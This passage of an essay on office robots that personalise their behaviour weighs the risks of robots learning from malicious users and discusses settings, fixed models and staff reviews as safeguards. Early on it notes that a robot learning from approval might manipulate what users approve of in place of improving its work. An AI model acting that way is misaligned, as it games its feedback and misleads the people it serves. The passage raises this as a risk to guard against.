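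### Who steers whom

An agent that learns from its users will also learn from malicious ones. An employee could teach the office robot to hide a rival's papers, and the robot would be adapting to its users just as coexistence requires. The robot can also influence its users. If it learns from their approval, changing what they approve of may be easier than improving its work.

In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) say a physical robot could make this worse. Some studies have found robots more persuasive than computers, and people may read a personalised gesture as a sign of care. But the evidence on trust is mixed. One experiment they review found no significant difference between a robot and a virtual version of it, and another found none between a robot and a smart speaker.

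Kuehn and colleagues acknowledge both dangers. They say developers should build agents that can recognise harmful behaviour and respond in a way that upholds safety, fairness and accountability, but they don't explain how. The robot would need to tell a colleague's legitimate preference from sabotage, and the difference may depend on local knowledge the robot lacks. They also expect that giving people responsibility for their own agents will produce a varied population. Variety might limit how far any one bad lesson spreads, but a safety inspector would then have thousands of different robots to examine.

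### Cheaper measures

A maker can protect some local variety by offering several fixed models instead of a robot that learns. One might sort by kind and another by project. Engineers could test each model before delivery, and customers could learn how it behaves. This would work only if the models differed in ways that matter to the offices, as mixtures of AI models did in some creative tasks, and if each office got one that suited it. Makers can also keep old versions available, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

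Settings would let each office keep the practice that suits it from the start. The publisher could set its robot to clear paper after eight days, and the accountants could choose two. In the office model, a robot that learned from each office separately did eventually adopt each office's practice, but only after drawing the staff away from it for months.

Andriella and colleagues write that settings chosen by users are more transparent than a robot's own inferences, but take effort and training, and put people with less time, confidence or technical skill at a disadvantage. People may also leave the defaults alone, much as programmers let their assistants choose 42. A maker could reduce this risk by asking about only the few choices that vary most between offices. Having fewer settings would also make testing easier, since even ten yes-or-no settings allow 1,024 combinations.

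The third measure is to review local practice before and after the robot arrives. Staff would write down how they work now, what they would be sorry to lose, and a date for deciding whether to keep the robot. On that date they would compare the office with what they wrote, instead of trying to imagine working without a machine they have come to rely on. The planning visits by Xu and colleagues took 60 to 90 minutes per family, which suggests that a first review need not take long.

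The first review should probably come within a few months, while people are still willing to change a new technology, and later ones as the office changes. A record would also help if the staff had come to like the robot's way. The publisher might find that coloured stickers work better than left and right, and keep them even if the robot goes back.
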